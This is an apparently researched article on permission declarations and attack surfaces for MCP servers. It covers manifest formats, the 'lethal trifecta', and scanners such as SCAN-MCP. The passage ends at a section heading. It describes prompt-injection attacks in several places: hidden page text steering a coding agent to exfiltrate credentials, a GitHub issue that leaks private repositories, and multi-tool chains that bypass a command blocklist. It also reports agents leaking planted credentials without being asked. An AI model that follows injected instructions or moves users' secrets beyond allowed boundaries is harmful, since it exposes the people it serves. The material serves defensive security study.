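A server that had to run the version control program Git would add `exec:spawn:git`. To avoid ambiguity, capgate rejects relative paths and invalid port numbers instead of inferring the intended values.

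capgate then converts the declarations into settings for a sandbox, but in doing so it merges them into one policy for the whole server. In its GitHub example, one tool reads a folder called `/workspace` and another writes to it, so the server gets write access whichever tool the agent calls. For `notes-digest`, the merged policy would let the code behind `read_notes` contact the web service too. The tools share a single process, and separating them would mean starting a new sandbox for each call. capgate's documentation describes this as possible but expensive, and its developer has put it off until a user asks for it.

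Some limits don't fit into a sandbox policy. Before settling on the format, capgate's developer tried it on ten existing servers. Nine were easy to describe, but two of those nine had claimed limits that a sandbox can't check, such as a database server running only read-only transactions. capgate records these claims as `assert` entries and leaves the host to verify them in some other way. The tenth server controlled a web browser with its own sandbox and needed special treatment.

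Huang, Tang and colleagues suggest adding a field called `fs_scope` to MCP's `tools/list` reply, where each tool would declare the paths it wants to read and write. A client could show the user these paths and then enforce the approved policy on the server. The field might hold two sets of paths, one for reading and writing and one for reading only. For a tool that adds files to a Git repository, the first set would contain the repository and the second would contain the libraries the server needs to run. In their study, software inferred both sets, and the researchers didn't measure how accurate the sets were.

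The proposal covers only files, so `notes-digest` would still have nowhere to declare its web service. Timing is also a problem, because a client gets the reply to `tools/list` only after the server has started, whereas a host can read a separate manifest file beforehand. To use `fs_scope` safely, the host would have to start the server in a tight sandbox and then relax the limits.

Pelov (2026), in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, points out that MCP tool declarations carry no version number or digest, a short code computed from a file to detect changes. Nothing therefore ties the declaration a user reviewed to the one in force when the agent makes a call. An `fs_scope` field would have the same weakness. capgate works around this by computing its own digest from the server's name, version and capability strings. This digest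 changes when someone edits a permission but not when they edit a description, and it doesn't reveal whether the code has changed.

### Catalogues and runtimes in use

Stacklok's ToolHive, Docker's MCP tools and Microsoft's Wassette already have fields for file and network access. ToolHive and Docker's tools run servers in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and network settings. Wassette runs tools as WebAssembly components. WebAssembly is a portable program format, and code in this format can't access the computer unless the program running it allows it.

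| Format | Commands | Files | Network | Declared for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentManifest | Yes or no | Yes or no; the user picks paths later | Yes or no; the author or user picks URLs | Server |
| mcp-scan | Command names | Paths | Hosts | Server |
| capgate | Program names | Paths | Hosts and ports | Tool, then merged |
| `fs_scope` (proposed) | No field | Paths | No field | Tool |
| ToolHive | No field | Paths | Hosts and ports | Server |
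| Docker's catalogue | No field | Folders to share | Hosts, or no network | Server |
| Wassette | No field | Paths | Hosts | Component |

None of the three products has a field for command execution. This matters less in a container, because any command the server starts runs in that same container and can reach only the same files and hosts. But someone reading a ToolHive or Docker entry can't tell whether the server runs commands.

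ToolHive calls its declarations permission profiles. Stacklok's *Custom permissions* describes three parts: paths the server may read, paths it may write, and rules for outgoing connections. A profile for `notes-digest` would be:

```json
{
  "read": ["/notes"],
  "network": {
    "outbound": {
      "allow_host": ["summaries.example.com"],
      "allow_port": [443]
    }
  }
}
```

The `/notes` path is inside the container, so it can be the same for every user. Each user mounts their own notes folder there when they start the server. The setting for unlimited network access is called `insecure_allow_all`, which makes a broad profile easy to spot.

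According to Stacklok's *Registry JSON schema*, the company's catalogue of servers stores these profiles in the `_meta` field, under a key reserved for data from the publisher. In the schema's example, a server that looks up known software vulnerabilities declares one host, `api.osv.dev`, and one port. ToolHive has enforced such host lists by default since version 0.30.1. However, Stacklok's *Network isolation* explains that a server without a profile may contact any host over HTTP or HTTPS, so omitting the profile gives a server broader network access than an accurate profile would.

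Docker catalogue entries have fields that include `volumes` for shared folders, `allowHosts` and `disableNetwork`, as listed on the Go documentation site pkg.go.dev. In an example from Docker's *MCP Catalog Management*, the entry gives a shared folder's path inside the container and leaves a placeholder for its path on the user's disk. This is close to AgentManifest's two steps, with a settings form in place of a consent prompt.

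Contributors write the entries, and Docker's staff review each one before publishing it. Docker's guide recommends a setup program that lets contributors add environment variables, secrets and volumes. The guide doesn't mention network hosts, so a contributor could easily leave them out. The host list may also have no effect unless the user turns on a separate option that blocks forbidden network access. Docker's documentation lists no default for that option, while the one that blocks secrets is on by default.

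Wassette has the strictest starting point. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes it as deny-by-default: a component without a policy can't open files or contact any host. The policy file lists allowed hosts, environment variables, and storage locations with read or write access. In its examples of bad policies, Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* calls read and write access to the whole disk "too permissive" and a wildcard for all subdomains of a site "too broad".

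The same guide's list of commonly needed domains nevertheless includes `*.amazonaws.com`. Amazon rents out storage under that domain to anyone, including attackers, so a component with this entry could send data to an attacker's storage while staying within its declared scope. A host entry limits where data can go only if a trusted party controls everything at that address.

Microsoft recommends that users change permissions by asking their agent, which then calls a tool such as `grant-storage-permission`. This is convenient, but a prompt injection could trigger the same call. If the host doesn't require the user's approval first, the injection might broaden a narrow policy mid-session.

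### How widely anyone uses them

AgentManifest remains mostly a research format. Bühler and colleagues write that developers would bundle manifests with servers once they adopt AgentBound, and a developer who answers "all seems correct" on GitHub may not have added the file to the project. dortort's version had no stars on GitHub, and its last recorded change came within hours of its creation in February 2026. capgate was at version 0.0.4 with 344 downloads.

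The commercial catalogues have a wider reach but still cover a small part of the whole. Docker says its catalogue has more than 300 servers, while Huang, Tang and colleagues counted 21,097 listings across nine registries. Even in Docker's catalogue, an entry doesn't have to name any hosts. Wassette can't run existing MCP servers until developers rewrite them, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

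ToolHive and Docker avoid that problem by keeping the permissions in a catalogue entry, separate from the server's code. But the permissions then aren't distributed with the server. If a user starts it with `npx`, as in the Claude Desktop tutorial, the host doesn't read the catalogue entry and its limits don't apply.

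## What each kind of access gives an attacker, alone and combined

An attacker who writes a server, or takes over its package, controls the server's code and can use every permission the process has. An attacker who relies on prompt injection can only lead the agent to call tools with arguments the attacker chooses, so the gain depends on what the tools do with those arguments. Prompt injection is the more useful case for judging a permission scope because it also applies to non-malicious servers.

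### Exec

A tool that runs any shell command lets an attacker do nearly everything the user's account can do. Most computers already have programs that read and change files and send data over the internet, so the attacker doesn't have to install anything. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called `execute-command` that could fetch a web page containing hostile instructions, read a file of API keys and upload the keys to the attacker.

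Unconfined command execution includes filesystem and network access, so narrow filesystem and network entries in a manifest don't limit an attacker unless a sandbox also covers every program the server starts.

Restricting the agent to a list of single-purpose programs removes most of this access, but some common programs do more than their names suggest. For example, `find` searches for files on Unix systems, but it can also delete them or start another program for each match. A tighter design fixes the command in the server's code except for one value that the agent fills in, such as the name of a test to run.

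Some servers run commands without offering a command tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes how this leads to command injection. The server's code inserts an argument, such as a file name, into a command line and passes it to a shell. Shells treat certain characters as separators between commands, so a crafted file name can add the attacker's own command. The attacker can then execute commands through a tool whose contract covers only files. A server's author can prevent this by using a library function, or by starting the program directly and passing the arguments as separate values.

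Client software can have the same flaw. The `mcp-remote` package, which connects to remote servers, let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer by supplying a crafted address during sign-in. The package had more than 437,000 downloads, according to Errico and colleagues.

### Filesystem

File reading exposes credentials because programs often store them in ordinary files. These credentials include SSH keys, cloud access keys and the project passwords that developers keep in `.env` files. An attacker with a copy of an SSH key can log in from another computer, even after the session ends, until the owner replaces the key. A sandbox around the MCP server can't prevent those logins.

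Attackers can also target the host's settings. In the main example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent reads `mcp.json`, a settings file that holds API keys for other servers, so one readable file can expose several accounts. *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* (Morrow, 2026) reported that many MCP users kept access tokens in plain text where their agents could reach them. These tokens were often long-lived and had more permissions than necessary.

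Limiting a server to one project folder protects keys elsewhere in the user's home directory, but not a `.env` file inside the project. The limit also depends on the server resolving each path to its real location before checking it, and even the official Git server has had flaws in its path checks.

An attacker who can write files can destroy or alter data, and can often get code to run later. Shen and colleagues give the example of `.bashrc`, a file of commands that a common Unix shell runs when the user opens a terminal. If an injected instruction leads the agent to add a line to this file, that line runs in every new terminal until somebody removes it, with the user's full permissions and outside any sandbox around the server. The host's settings file carries a similar risk because it contains the commands that start MCP servers.

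A server that only saves reports can be limited to writing in a folder from which nothing runs, so an attacker can't use its write access to run code. A coding agent can't work that way, because its job is to write code that the developer will run. Limiting its writes to the project folder still protects `.bashrc`, but a hostile line in a test script will run the next time the developer runs the tests.

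An MCP server with write access can also send data off the computer without network permission by saving a file in a folder that a cloud service syncs or a web server publishes.

### Network

Network access lets a tool fetch text that outsiders may have written, such as web pages, emails and bug reports, any of which can contain a prompt injection.

The same tools can send data out in the addresses they request, as with `capture_page`. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that data can leave through any tool that can make an HTTP request, even one that only loads an image, or through a link the user clicks.

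An attacker can also use the server to reach machines that aren't open to the internet, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A server on an office laptop may be able to open a router's administration page or an unprotected database. On a rented cloud machine, a request to one fixed internal address can return the machine's credentials. Shen and colleagues cite industry figures that up to 30% of tested MCP servers were vulnerable to SSRF and 33% of tools allowed unrestricted network access. Both figures come from companies with their own MCP products, so they are only a rough guide.

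A short list of permitted hosts blocks these internal addresses and the attacker's own machine. It needs to apply to the address the server finally connects to, because a permitted site may redirect the request, and a domain's owner can change where its name points between the check and the connection. Hostile text can still arrive from a permitted host such as a code-hosting site, where strangers can post, and an attacker can also collect data from public posts there. A company's internal reporting service would be much safer to permit, since outsiders can't read from it or write to it.

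### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by reading the private data and sending it out through the external channel. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

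The three capabilities don't match the three permission scopes one to one.

| Permission | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfined exec | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File reading | Yes | If outsiders wrote some of the files | No |
| File writing | No | No | Only through a shared or published folder |
| Network access to any host | If internal services are within reach | Yes | Yes |

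An attacker who can read files and has unrestricted network access can send those files out without command execution. More than half of the popular servers that Bühler and colleagues examined needed to read files and make some outgoing network connections, although many may need only a few folders or hosts.

Willison also reports that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding application. A web page that looked like a developer guide contained instructions in one-pixel type, which reached the model through the browser. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site.

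Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, and attackers can keep rewording their instructions. But the advice is hard to follow. An email assistant has all three capabilities by design, since it reads private mail, receives messages from strangers, and sends replies. Morrow accepts that the attack on GitHub's server was valid and calls the conflict between usefulness and safety unresolved.

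The trifecta also covers only data theft. A hostile document can cause an agent with write access to delete the user's files without any private data leaving the computer. Removing network access keeps secrets from leaking but doesn't prevent the deletion.

### Permissions add up across a session

When a host loads several servers, an attacker who steers the agent can use the tools of all of them. Shen and colleagues describe this as the union of the tools' capabilities. If one server can read a folder and another can contact any website, the agent can do both, even though neither server can do both on its own.

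The `notes-digest` server with the narrow manifest can read one folder and contact one host. Suppose the user also loads a server with the `capture_page` tool, which fetches web pages but can't read files. A hostile page could include instructions for the agent to call `read_notes` and then open an address that contains the text of the notes. Both servers stay within their limits. The notes pass from one to the other through the model's context, which a sandbox around either server doesn't cover.

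The Model Context Protocol blog's post on annotations calls the risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". For example, whether a tool that searches emails is safe depends on what other tools the agent has. The post also describes an attack in which researchers combined a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. The code tool mattered most, because an agent with an unrestricted shell needs only one injected instruction to leak data. The shell may be built into the host, where a review of the MCP servers alone would miss it.

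Labelling tools as read-only doesn't prevent attacks that combine them with other tools. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, describe attacks in which text from a read-only source triggers a write through another tool.

Zhao and colleagues measured how many tools could play a part in such a theft. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers, had a language model classify them from their descriptions, checked the results by hand and then ran the candidates. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7%) could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Of those, 19 could do more than one of these things, and two could do all three. The count of two may be too low, because the sample included 71 command-execution servers, and an unrestricted shell tool can do all three by definition. About 30% of the servers also needed accounts that were hard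 to obtain.

Zhao and colleagues then combined tools into ten chains, nine of them across different servers, and tried each chain ten times in the coding application Cursor. The user asked for something ordinary, such as the content of a web page, and the page contained the attacker's instructions. Nine chains leaked data at least once. Overall, 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded, including eight of the ten with a chain of a web fetcher, a file reader and an email tool. The chain that never worked ended in a tool for naming music collections, which had little to do with the other two tools. The researchers had switched on automatic execution, so the user could not refuse a call.

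The choice of model made a large difference. In a second experiment with the web, file and email chain, DeepSeek-R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet leaked none in 75 attempts each. That is good evidence that these two models could resist the three prompts tested, but an attacker could write others. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates are out of date.

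Data can also end up in the wrong place without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight ordinary servers, including ones for files, databases, a shell and a browser, and planted fake credentials in the workspace. The tasks they looked at, such as writing a summary or a script, could be completed without including the credentials. Across five models, the agents still carried credentials over a boundary in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs.

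For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the route the data took, and routes that began in a browser were among the worst. A boundary can separate two folders on the same computer, so many of these credentials never left the machine. More explicit instructions reduced the rate to 0.3% in the best case, with 80.5% of runs still producing useful work, but they helped some models much less than others. Each call was harmless on its own, so a user approving them one at a time could easily have missed the problem.

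### The GitHub server's 90 tools

A single server can also offer more access than its users need. Errico and colleagues counted over 90 tools in GitHub's official MCP server in 2025. Some could read pull requests (proposed code changes), while others could delete files or the logs of automated jobs. Someone who only wanted help reading pull requests could still give the agent the deletion tools, which an attacker could then use through a successful prompt injection.

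Willison describes an attack that used only this server, which provides all three parts of the trifecta. An attacker posts an issue (a public bug report) containing instructions. The agent reads the issue, retrieves information from the user's private repositories and publishes that information in a pull request. An access token limited to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading the private data, even with every tool switched on.

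GitHub has since reduced the number of tools, mainly because their descriptions took up space in the model's context and made agents less effective. The count peaked above 100, according to Morrow, and the default is now around 40. GitHub first let users choose groups of tools, but most kept the default settings, so changing the default had much more effect.

A server can shorten its tool list without reducing an agent's access. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged six tools for reading pull requests into one and introduced a `label_write` tool that can create, update or delete labels depending on an argument. The agent can do the same things as before with fewer tools. A client that blocks tools by name would have to block all three label operations or none.

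Enabling fewer tools reduces access. GitHub (2025) later added a setting for enabling individual tools. Its example is a user who needs only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests, but would otherwise have to load 27. These two can still bring in hostile text and read private code, but neither is meant to publish anything, so an attacker would need to send the code out through another server or the host.

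Since January 2026, the server has also hidden tools that the user's token doesn't permit, if it is one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens (GitHub, 2026). This prevents failed calls but doesn't reduce access, because GitHub would have refused those calls anyway.

A server's access can also grow after installation if it adds tools or gets new permissions. Shen and colleagues describe a server that gets write access for a new feature and keeps it after its developers drop the feature.

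### How the number of combinations grows

Order matters when one tool prepares something that another uses, so a reviewer has to consider ordered pairs. A set of *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, which is 6 for 3 tools, 462 for 22 and 8,010 for 90.

Loading two servers together creates pairs of tools that neither server has alone. If each server has nine tools, each has 72 ordered pairs, for a total of 144. Together, their 18 tools form 306 ordered pairs, so 162 of them contain one tool from each server.

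Most pairs are harmless, and an attacker can't always connect two weaknesses in the same server. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk assessment of open-source servers, found that weaknesses in the data a server exposes occurred together with protocol weaknesses, such as poor access control, in 88% of cases. This makes attack chains plausible, but showing that one works requires tracing what passes from one tool to the next and then trying it.

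### How SCAN-MCP looks for chains

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a scanner built to find chains of tools within one server. Ordinary code analysis follows calls between functions, but two MCP tools may never call each other. They are connected only when an agent or user decides to run one after the other.

SCAN-MCP first looks for the code behind each tool. It searches for common ways of registering tools, and a language model proposes which function implements each one. SCAN-MCP accepts the proposal only if it can find the function in the server's own code and verify that it is linked to the tool. It then collects that function and the local functions it calls, but doesn't look inside third-party libraries. SCAN-MCP left out 9,654 of the study's 90,200 tools (10.7%) because it couldn't match them to their code.

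The model then lists each tool's sources and sinks. A source is where data enters the tool, such as an argument from the user. A sink is an operation that can do harm, such as writing a file or running a command. SCAN-MCP also looks for flaws that need only one tool.

SCAN-MCP finds chains by building a graph with each tool as a point. For every ordered pair, the model checks whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second, or whether the first could create a condition the second needs. If so, SCAN-MCP draws an arrow from the first to the second. At the rates Zha and colleagues measured on a server with 22 tools, checking all 8,010 pairs of a 90-tool server would take about an hour and cost a little over $3.

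Longer chains are a bigger problem, since 90 tools can form more than 61 million ordered sequences of four. SCAN-MCP therefore follows only the arrows it has drawn, and keeps a chain only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It starts with a tool that accepts untrusted input.
- It ends with a tool that can affect the server's computer or expose data to the network.
- It doesn't use the same tool twice.
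- Data passes between tools in at least one step.
- It has no more than four tools.

For each remaining candidate, the model writes a test with a sequence of calls, their inputs and an effect to look for. SCAN-MCP counts this as a report before anyone runs the test. The report becomes a confirmed finding only if a person runs the test in an isolated virtual machine and sees the predicted effect.

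### Two chains that worked

In the study's main example, a server has one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool checks the text of each command against a list of forbidden ones, so it blocks a direct request to delete files. But it doesn't check the contents of any file that a command runs. An attacker can have the file-writing tool save a script containing the forbidden operation, then have the command tool run it. This command passes the check because it contains only the script's name.

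An agent that can both write files and run commands can put a forbidden command in a script and then run the script. A reviewer who looked at the tools separately could reasonably miss this and conclude that the file writer only creates files and the command tool blocks dangerous commands. A longer list of forbidden commands wouldn't help. The server needs either a sandbox around whatever the command starts or a rule that the agent can't run files it has written, though that rule would often be impractical for a coding agent.

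Another confirmed chain used a browser server and no command tool. The agent opened a website controlled by the attacker, clicked the button for choosing a file, and called the upload tool with the path of a sensitive file on the user's computer, which sent the file to the attacker's website. When Zha and colleagues reported this to the vendor of a widely used browser server, the vendor considered it outside the project's security scope. About two weeks later, an update to how the server handled upload paths fixed the problem.

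### What the reports show

Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP on 10,121 servers they collected between April and July 2025. It produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31.05%) were chains. The reports are unconfirmed, and the percentage doesn't measure how common dangerous chains are. Some reports also overlap. When the researchers grouped reports with the same final tool and type of problem, they got 25,511 groups, and the share of chains fell to about 27%.

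The researchers tested all 150 reports for a sample of 100 servers, chosen to reflect the mix of programming languages and directories. They confirmed 124 (82.67%), including 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chains. The unconfirmed reports aren't all false alarms, because some tests needed accounts or services that weren't available.

They also ran only the last tool from each of the 19 confirmed chains, with the same starting conditions and several forms of input. None produced the predicted effect. This is the study's strongest evidence that the danger came from the combination, since a flaw in the last tool alone should have worked without the earlier steps. Some untested input might still make the last tool dangerous by itself.

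The researchers compared SCAN-MCP with four alternatives on the same 100 servers. Semgrep searches code for known patterns. AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent, uses a language model, and Cisco's mcp-scanner checks whether a tool's code matches its description. The fourth was SCAN-MCP's main model, analyzing the code without the mapping, graph or checks.

| Method | Chains confirmed | Single-tool flaws confirmed | Share of reports confirmed |
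|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 19 of 20 | 105 of 130 | 82.67% |
| Model alone | 6 of 8 | 58 of 118 | 50.79% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 0 of 0 | 70 of 191 | 36.65% |
| Semgrep | 0 of 0 | 27 of 141 | 19.15% |
| mcp-scanner | 0 of 0 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

The last three examined tools separately in this test, so they couldn't have found any chains. SCAN-MCP also missed real flaws, including 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found. When Zha and colleagues switched off some of SCAN-MCP's filters, the number of reports rose from 150 to 519, and they confirmed 44 more flaws, eight of them chains. The filters save reviewers a lot of work, but an empty report doesn't show that a server is safe.

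With 19 of only 20 chain reports confirmed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 99%, and the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. None of the 20 reports came from a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers produced 30.9% of the chain reports in the full collection. The precision for a server as large as GitHub's is therefore unknown.

A confirmed chain also doesn't show that an agent would carry it out. The analysts called the tools themselves, so they didn't test whether a hostile web page could get a model to make the same calls. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the answer varies greatly between models.

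SCAN-MCP examines one server at a time, so it would miss the leak from `notes-digest` through `capture_page`. To find that chain, a scanner would need a list of the servers the user has loaded together, and a directory that scans each server before listing it doesn't have that information.

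## How a static scanner works out which permissions a server uses

Few MCP servers come with a manifest, so directories and scan reports often rely on permissions inferred by a static scanner. The scanner looks for operations that need a permission, such as starting a program, opening a file or contacting a website, and lists each one. SCAN-MCP needs similar information about each tool before it can look for chains, but many scanners produce only the list.

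### What a scanner reads

Source code provides the most detail because it contains the operations a server performs. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a text editor server for viewing and changing files. When an agent asks to view a folder, the server inserts the folder's path into a shell command. Someone who read only the tool's description wouldn't expect it to run commands, but the shell call is easy to find in the code.

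Some scanners read only the tool contract. The *Threat Categories* documentation for mcp-scanner, an open-source tool, lists keywords that the scanner looks for in descriptions and argument schemas, such as "execute" and "shell", along with root folders and phrases such as "any URL". Reading the contract is useful when the source code isn't available, as with many remote servers, but most descriptions contain little about security. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) studied 1,856 tools and found that only 7% of descriptions were security-aware and 325 tools had annotations.

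Reading tool descriptions can also require running the server. Cisco's scanner, also called mcp-scanner, connects to servers to get their tool lists, according to AppSec Santa (2026). A local server has to be running to answer, so a malicious package could run harmful code during the scan.

The third possible input is the client's settings file. CallLint's *Review tool permissions before your agent runs them* describes a scanner that reads only this file and never installs or starts the server. In the Claude Desktop example, it would find `npx`, a package name and two folders. It could report that the user means to share those folders, but it couldn't check whether the server's code stays inside them. CallLint has a separate verdict, UNKNOWN, for access it can't verify. mception, which reads source code, returns "inconclusive" if it can't fetch or inspect a server.

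### Finding the calls

The simplest method is to search the code for certain text. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which uses rules made up of keywords and regular expressions (patterns that describe text). For example, `subprocess.run` indicates command execution in Python, and `open` with the argument `'w'` indicates file writing.

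Text search is fast, but it can't distinguish a function call from a mention of the function. A comment telling developers never to use `os.system` can match the same pattern as a line that uses it. In JavaScript, a function named `exec` may start a program or search text, depending on the object it belongs to.

Other scanners parse the code into a syntax tree, in which each function call and argument is a separate item. This prevents matches in comments, and a scanner that also tracks imports can tell the two kinds of `exec` apart. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used syntax trees for Python, JavaScript and Java, and switched to regular expressions for files with syntax errors.

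Data-flow analysis shows where an argument comes from, which a syntax tree alone does not. It follows a value from the tool's input, through any functions that handle it, to the call that uses it. The scanner first has to find where each tool's code begins, which is difficult because developers register tools in many ways. Hou and colleagues found that only 54 of 100 Python servers and 30 of 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers used the most direct form of declaration. Many of the rest sent every request through a shared function that used the tool's name to select the code to run.

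A scanner can still list a whole server's permissions without connecting them to tools. For instance, the entries in mcp-scan's lists give a file and line number but no tool name.

### From a line of code to a permission

The mcp-scan specification describes the remaining steps in detail, and the two `notes-digest` manifests follow its layout. Its publisher, MCP Hub Platform, labels it a "Standard", but it covers only one scanner and isn't part of MCP. This mcp-scan is unrelated to the better-known tool of the same name from Invariant Labs, later Snyk, which AppSec Santa describes as checking for changes in tool definitions.

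Suppose the author of `notes-digest` adds a third tool, which searches the notes with the Unix program `grep`. This is the server's code, without the lines that register the functions as tools:

```python
import os
import subprocess
import requests

NOTES = "/home/ana/project/notes"

def read_notes(name):
    return open(os.path.join(NOTES, name)).read()

def search_notes(word):
    return subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", word, NOTES], capture_output=True)

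def post_summary(text):
    key = os.environ["SUMMARY_API_KEY"]
    return requests.post("https://summaries.example.com/v1", json={"key": key, "text": text})
```

The scanner first produces findings, which are places in the code that match one of its security rules. It then assigns each finding to one of eight categories, based on the name of the rule and the kind of operation. A rule name that contains `subprocess` or `spawn` indicates the exec category, `file` or `read` indicates filesystem, and `http` or `request` indicates network.

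These text matches need exceptions. `open` indicates a file operation, except in `openai`, the name of a library for using OpenAI's models. The specification has no similar exception for `thread`, which contains `read`. It also doesn't define which category applies when a rule name matches two.

Next, the scanner extracts the target. For a command, the target is the program name, here `grep`. For a web request, the scanner searches for an address that starts with `http://` or `https://` and keeps the host name. For a file, it keeps the folder and replaces the file name with an asterisk, so code that opens only `/etc/passwd` gets the permission `/etc/*`. In the specification's examples, a target that is only a variable becomes a lone asterisk, which means any value.

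Each permission also gets a confidence level. "High" means the scanner found a direct call to a known function. "Medium" is for indirect evidence, such as an import, and "low" is for guesses based on names or text.

Finally, if two entries have the same category and target, the scanner keeps only the one with higher confidence. Each entry can hold only one location, so if five functions run `grep`, a reviewer sees only one of them.

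For `notes-digest`, these rules give four permissions:

| Category | Target | Confidence | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem (read) | `*` | High | 8 |
| Exec | `grep` | High | 11 |
| Environment variable | `SUMMARY_API_KEY` | High | 14 |
| Network | `summaries.example.com` | High | 15 |

The confidence level is easy to misread because the scanner can be confident that line 8 opens a file without having any evidence about which files the server opens. The asterisk only means that the rules couldn't extract a path. The specification's example includes a function that requests whatever address it receives. Its entry lists the host `*` and the protocol HTTPS, both with high confidence, although the function would also accept an unencrypted HTTP address.

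For `notes-digest`, `*` happens to be right. Python's `os.path.join` discards the first folder if the second part is an absolute path, so an agent could pass the location of Ana's SSH key and receive the key's contents. The author could fix this by resolving each path and refusing any outside the notes folder. But the result would still be `*`, because the path would still be a variable and the specification has no step that accounts for such checks.

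### Comparing the list with a manifest

If a server has a manifest, mcp-scan compares it with the inferred permissions and sorts the entries into three groups.

| Outcome | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: in the manifest and the code | The declaration is accurate | The declaration is so broad that almost anything matches |
| Undeclared: only in the code | The server has access its author didn't disclose | The author forgot to update the manifest, the code is unused, or the scanner made a mistake |
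| Overdeclared: only in the manifest | The author asked for too much | The server chooses the command or path while running, or the access happens inside a library |

The narrow manifest for `notes-digest` lists the notes folder, one host and one environment variable. The host and variable match the code, but the code also runs `grep`, which the manifest doesn't declare. The author added a tool without updating the manifest, but a command hidden on purpose would produce the same result.

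The file entry is harder to classify because the manifest allows one folder, while the scanner inferred access to any path. The specification has no rule for comparing the two. If the scanner requires identical text, it treats the `*` inferred from line 8 as undeclared and the notes folder as overdeclared.

The broad manifest, which allows any command, path or host, would probably produce a cleaner report. If an asterisk covers every specific value, all four inferred permissions match and only file writing is overdeclared. An author can therefore improve the result by declaring more access than the server needs. The specification rates a result with only overdeclared permissions as low risk, so a reviewer should also check how broad the manifest is.

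Tool descriptions can disagree with code in similar ways. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the two in 2,214 Python servers. They reported mismatches in 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a usable description and code (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one. In the most common kind, 35.4% of cases, the tool did less than described, much like a server that declares permissions it doesn't use. About a quarter involved undisclosed side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. Outdated documentation and gradual changes to a tool can cause such mismatches without any bad intent.

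The prompt's wording greatly affected the model's results. On 400 tools that people had checked, the model found 47% of the mismatches between description and code when asked whether the two agreed. When asked whether they disagreed, it found all the mismatches, but about a fifth of its reports were wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore used both prompts, with a third to settle conflicting answers.

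They report that this method found 97.5% of the mismatches in the sample. The share is probably lower across all the servers, because half the sample came from the small group of tools that the method had flagged. Weighting the results by the size of each group gives about 83%, though this estimate depends on only five missed cases.

A scanner can also compare code with tool annotations. mcpscan, one of several similarly named tools, has a rule that flags annotations as "misleading" when a tool's code can run commands, write files or use the network but the tool declares no hints. However, the protocol gives missing hints the most cautious defaults, so their absence shouldn't mislead a client that follows the rules.

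### Permission use across 2,562 servers

In an early large survey, Li, Li and colleagues collected 2,562 MCP servers from the directory MCP Market and found that 1,438 (56%) used network interfaces, 1,237 (48%) system interfaces and 613 (24%) file interfaces. The system category includes starting programs, changing environment variables and reading system settings, so the 48% figure doesn't show how many servers needed exec.

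Calling an interface isn't a flaw in itself, though the paper labels these results "threats". A weather server has to contact a weather service, and a file server has to open files. A call becomes a problem if an attacker can control what it does, or if the server doesn't need that access for its job. The survey's counts don't show how often either was true.

Li, Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers make more use of dangerous interfaces, because those with at most ten GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls". But the numbers in that column add up to exactly 2,562, so they must be counts of servers. Most servers simply have few stars. Dividing the other columns by these totals gives the share of servers that use each interface:

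| GitHub stars | Servers | Network | System | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Popular servers were much more likely to use system and file interfaces, the opposite of what the paper concluded. This difference may help explain why Bühler and colleagues, who studied the servers with the most stars, found that a much larger share needed to read files.

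Popular projects may use more interfaces partly because they contain more code. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for security weaknesses. With popularity, age and several other factors held constant, servers with about 2.7 times as many files had nearly twice the odds of a high-severity finding. More code gives a scanner more chances to find a match, whether or not the match is a real problem.

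### Why scanners report too much

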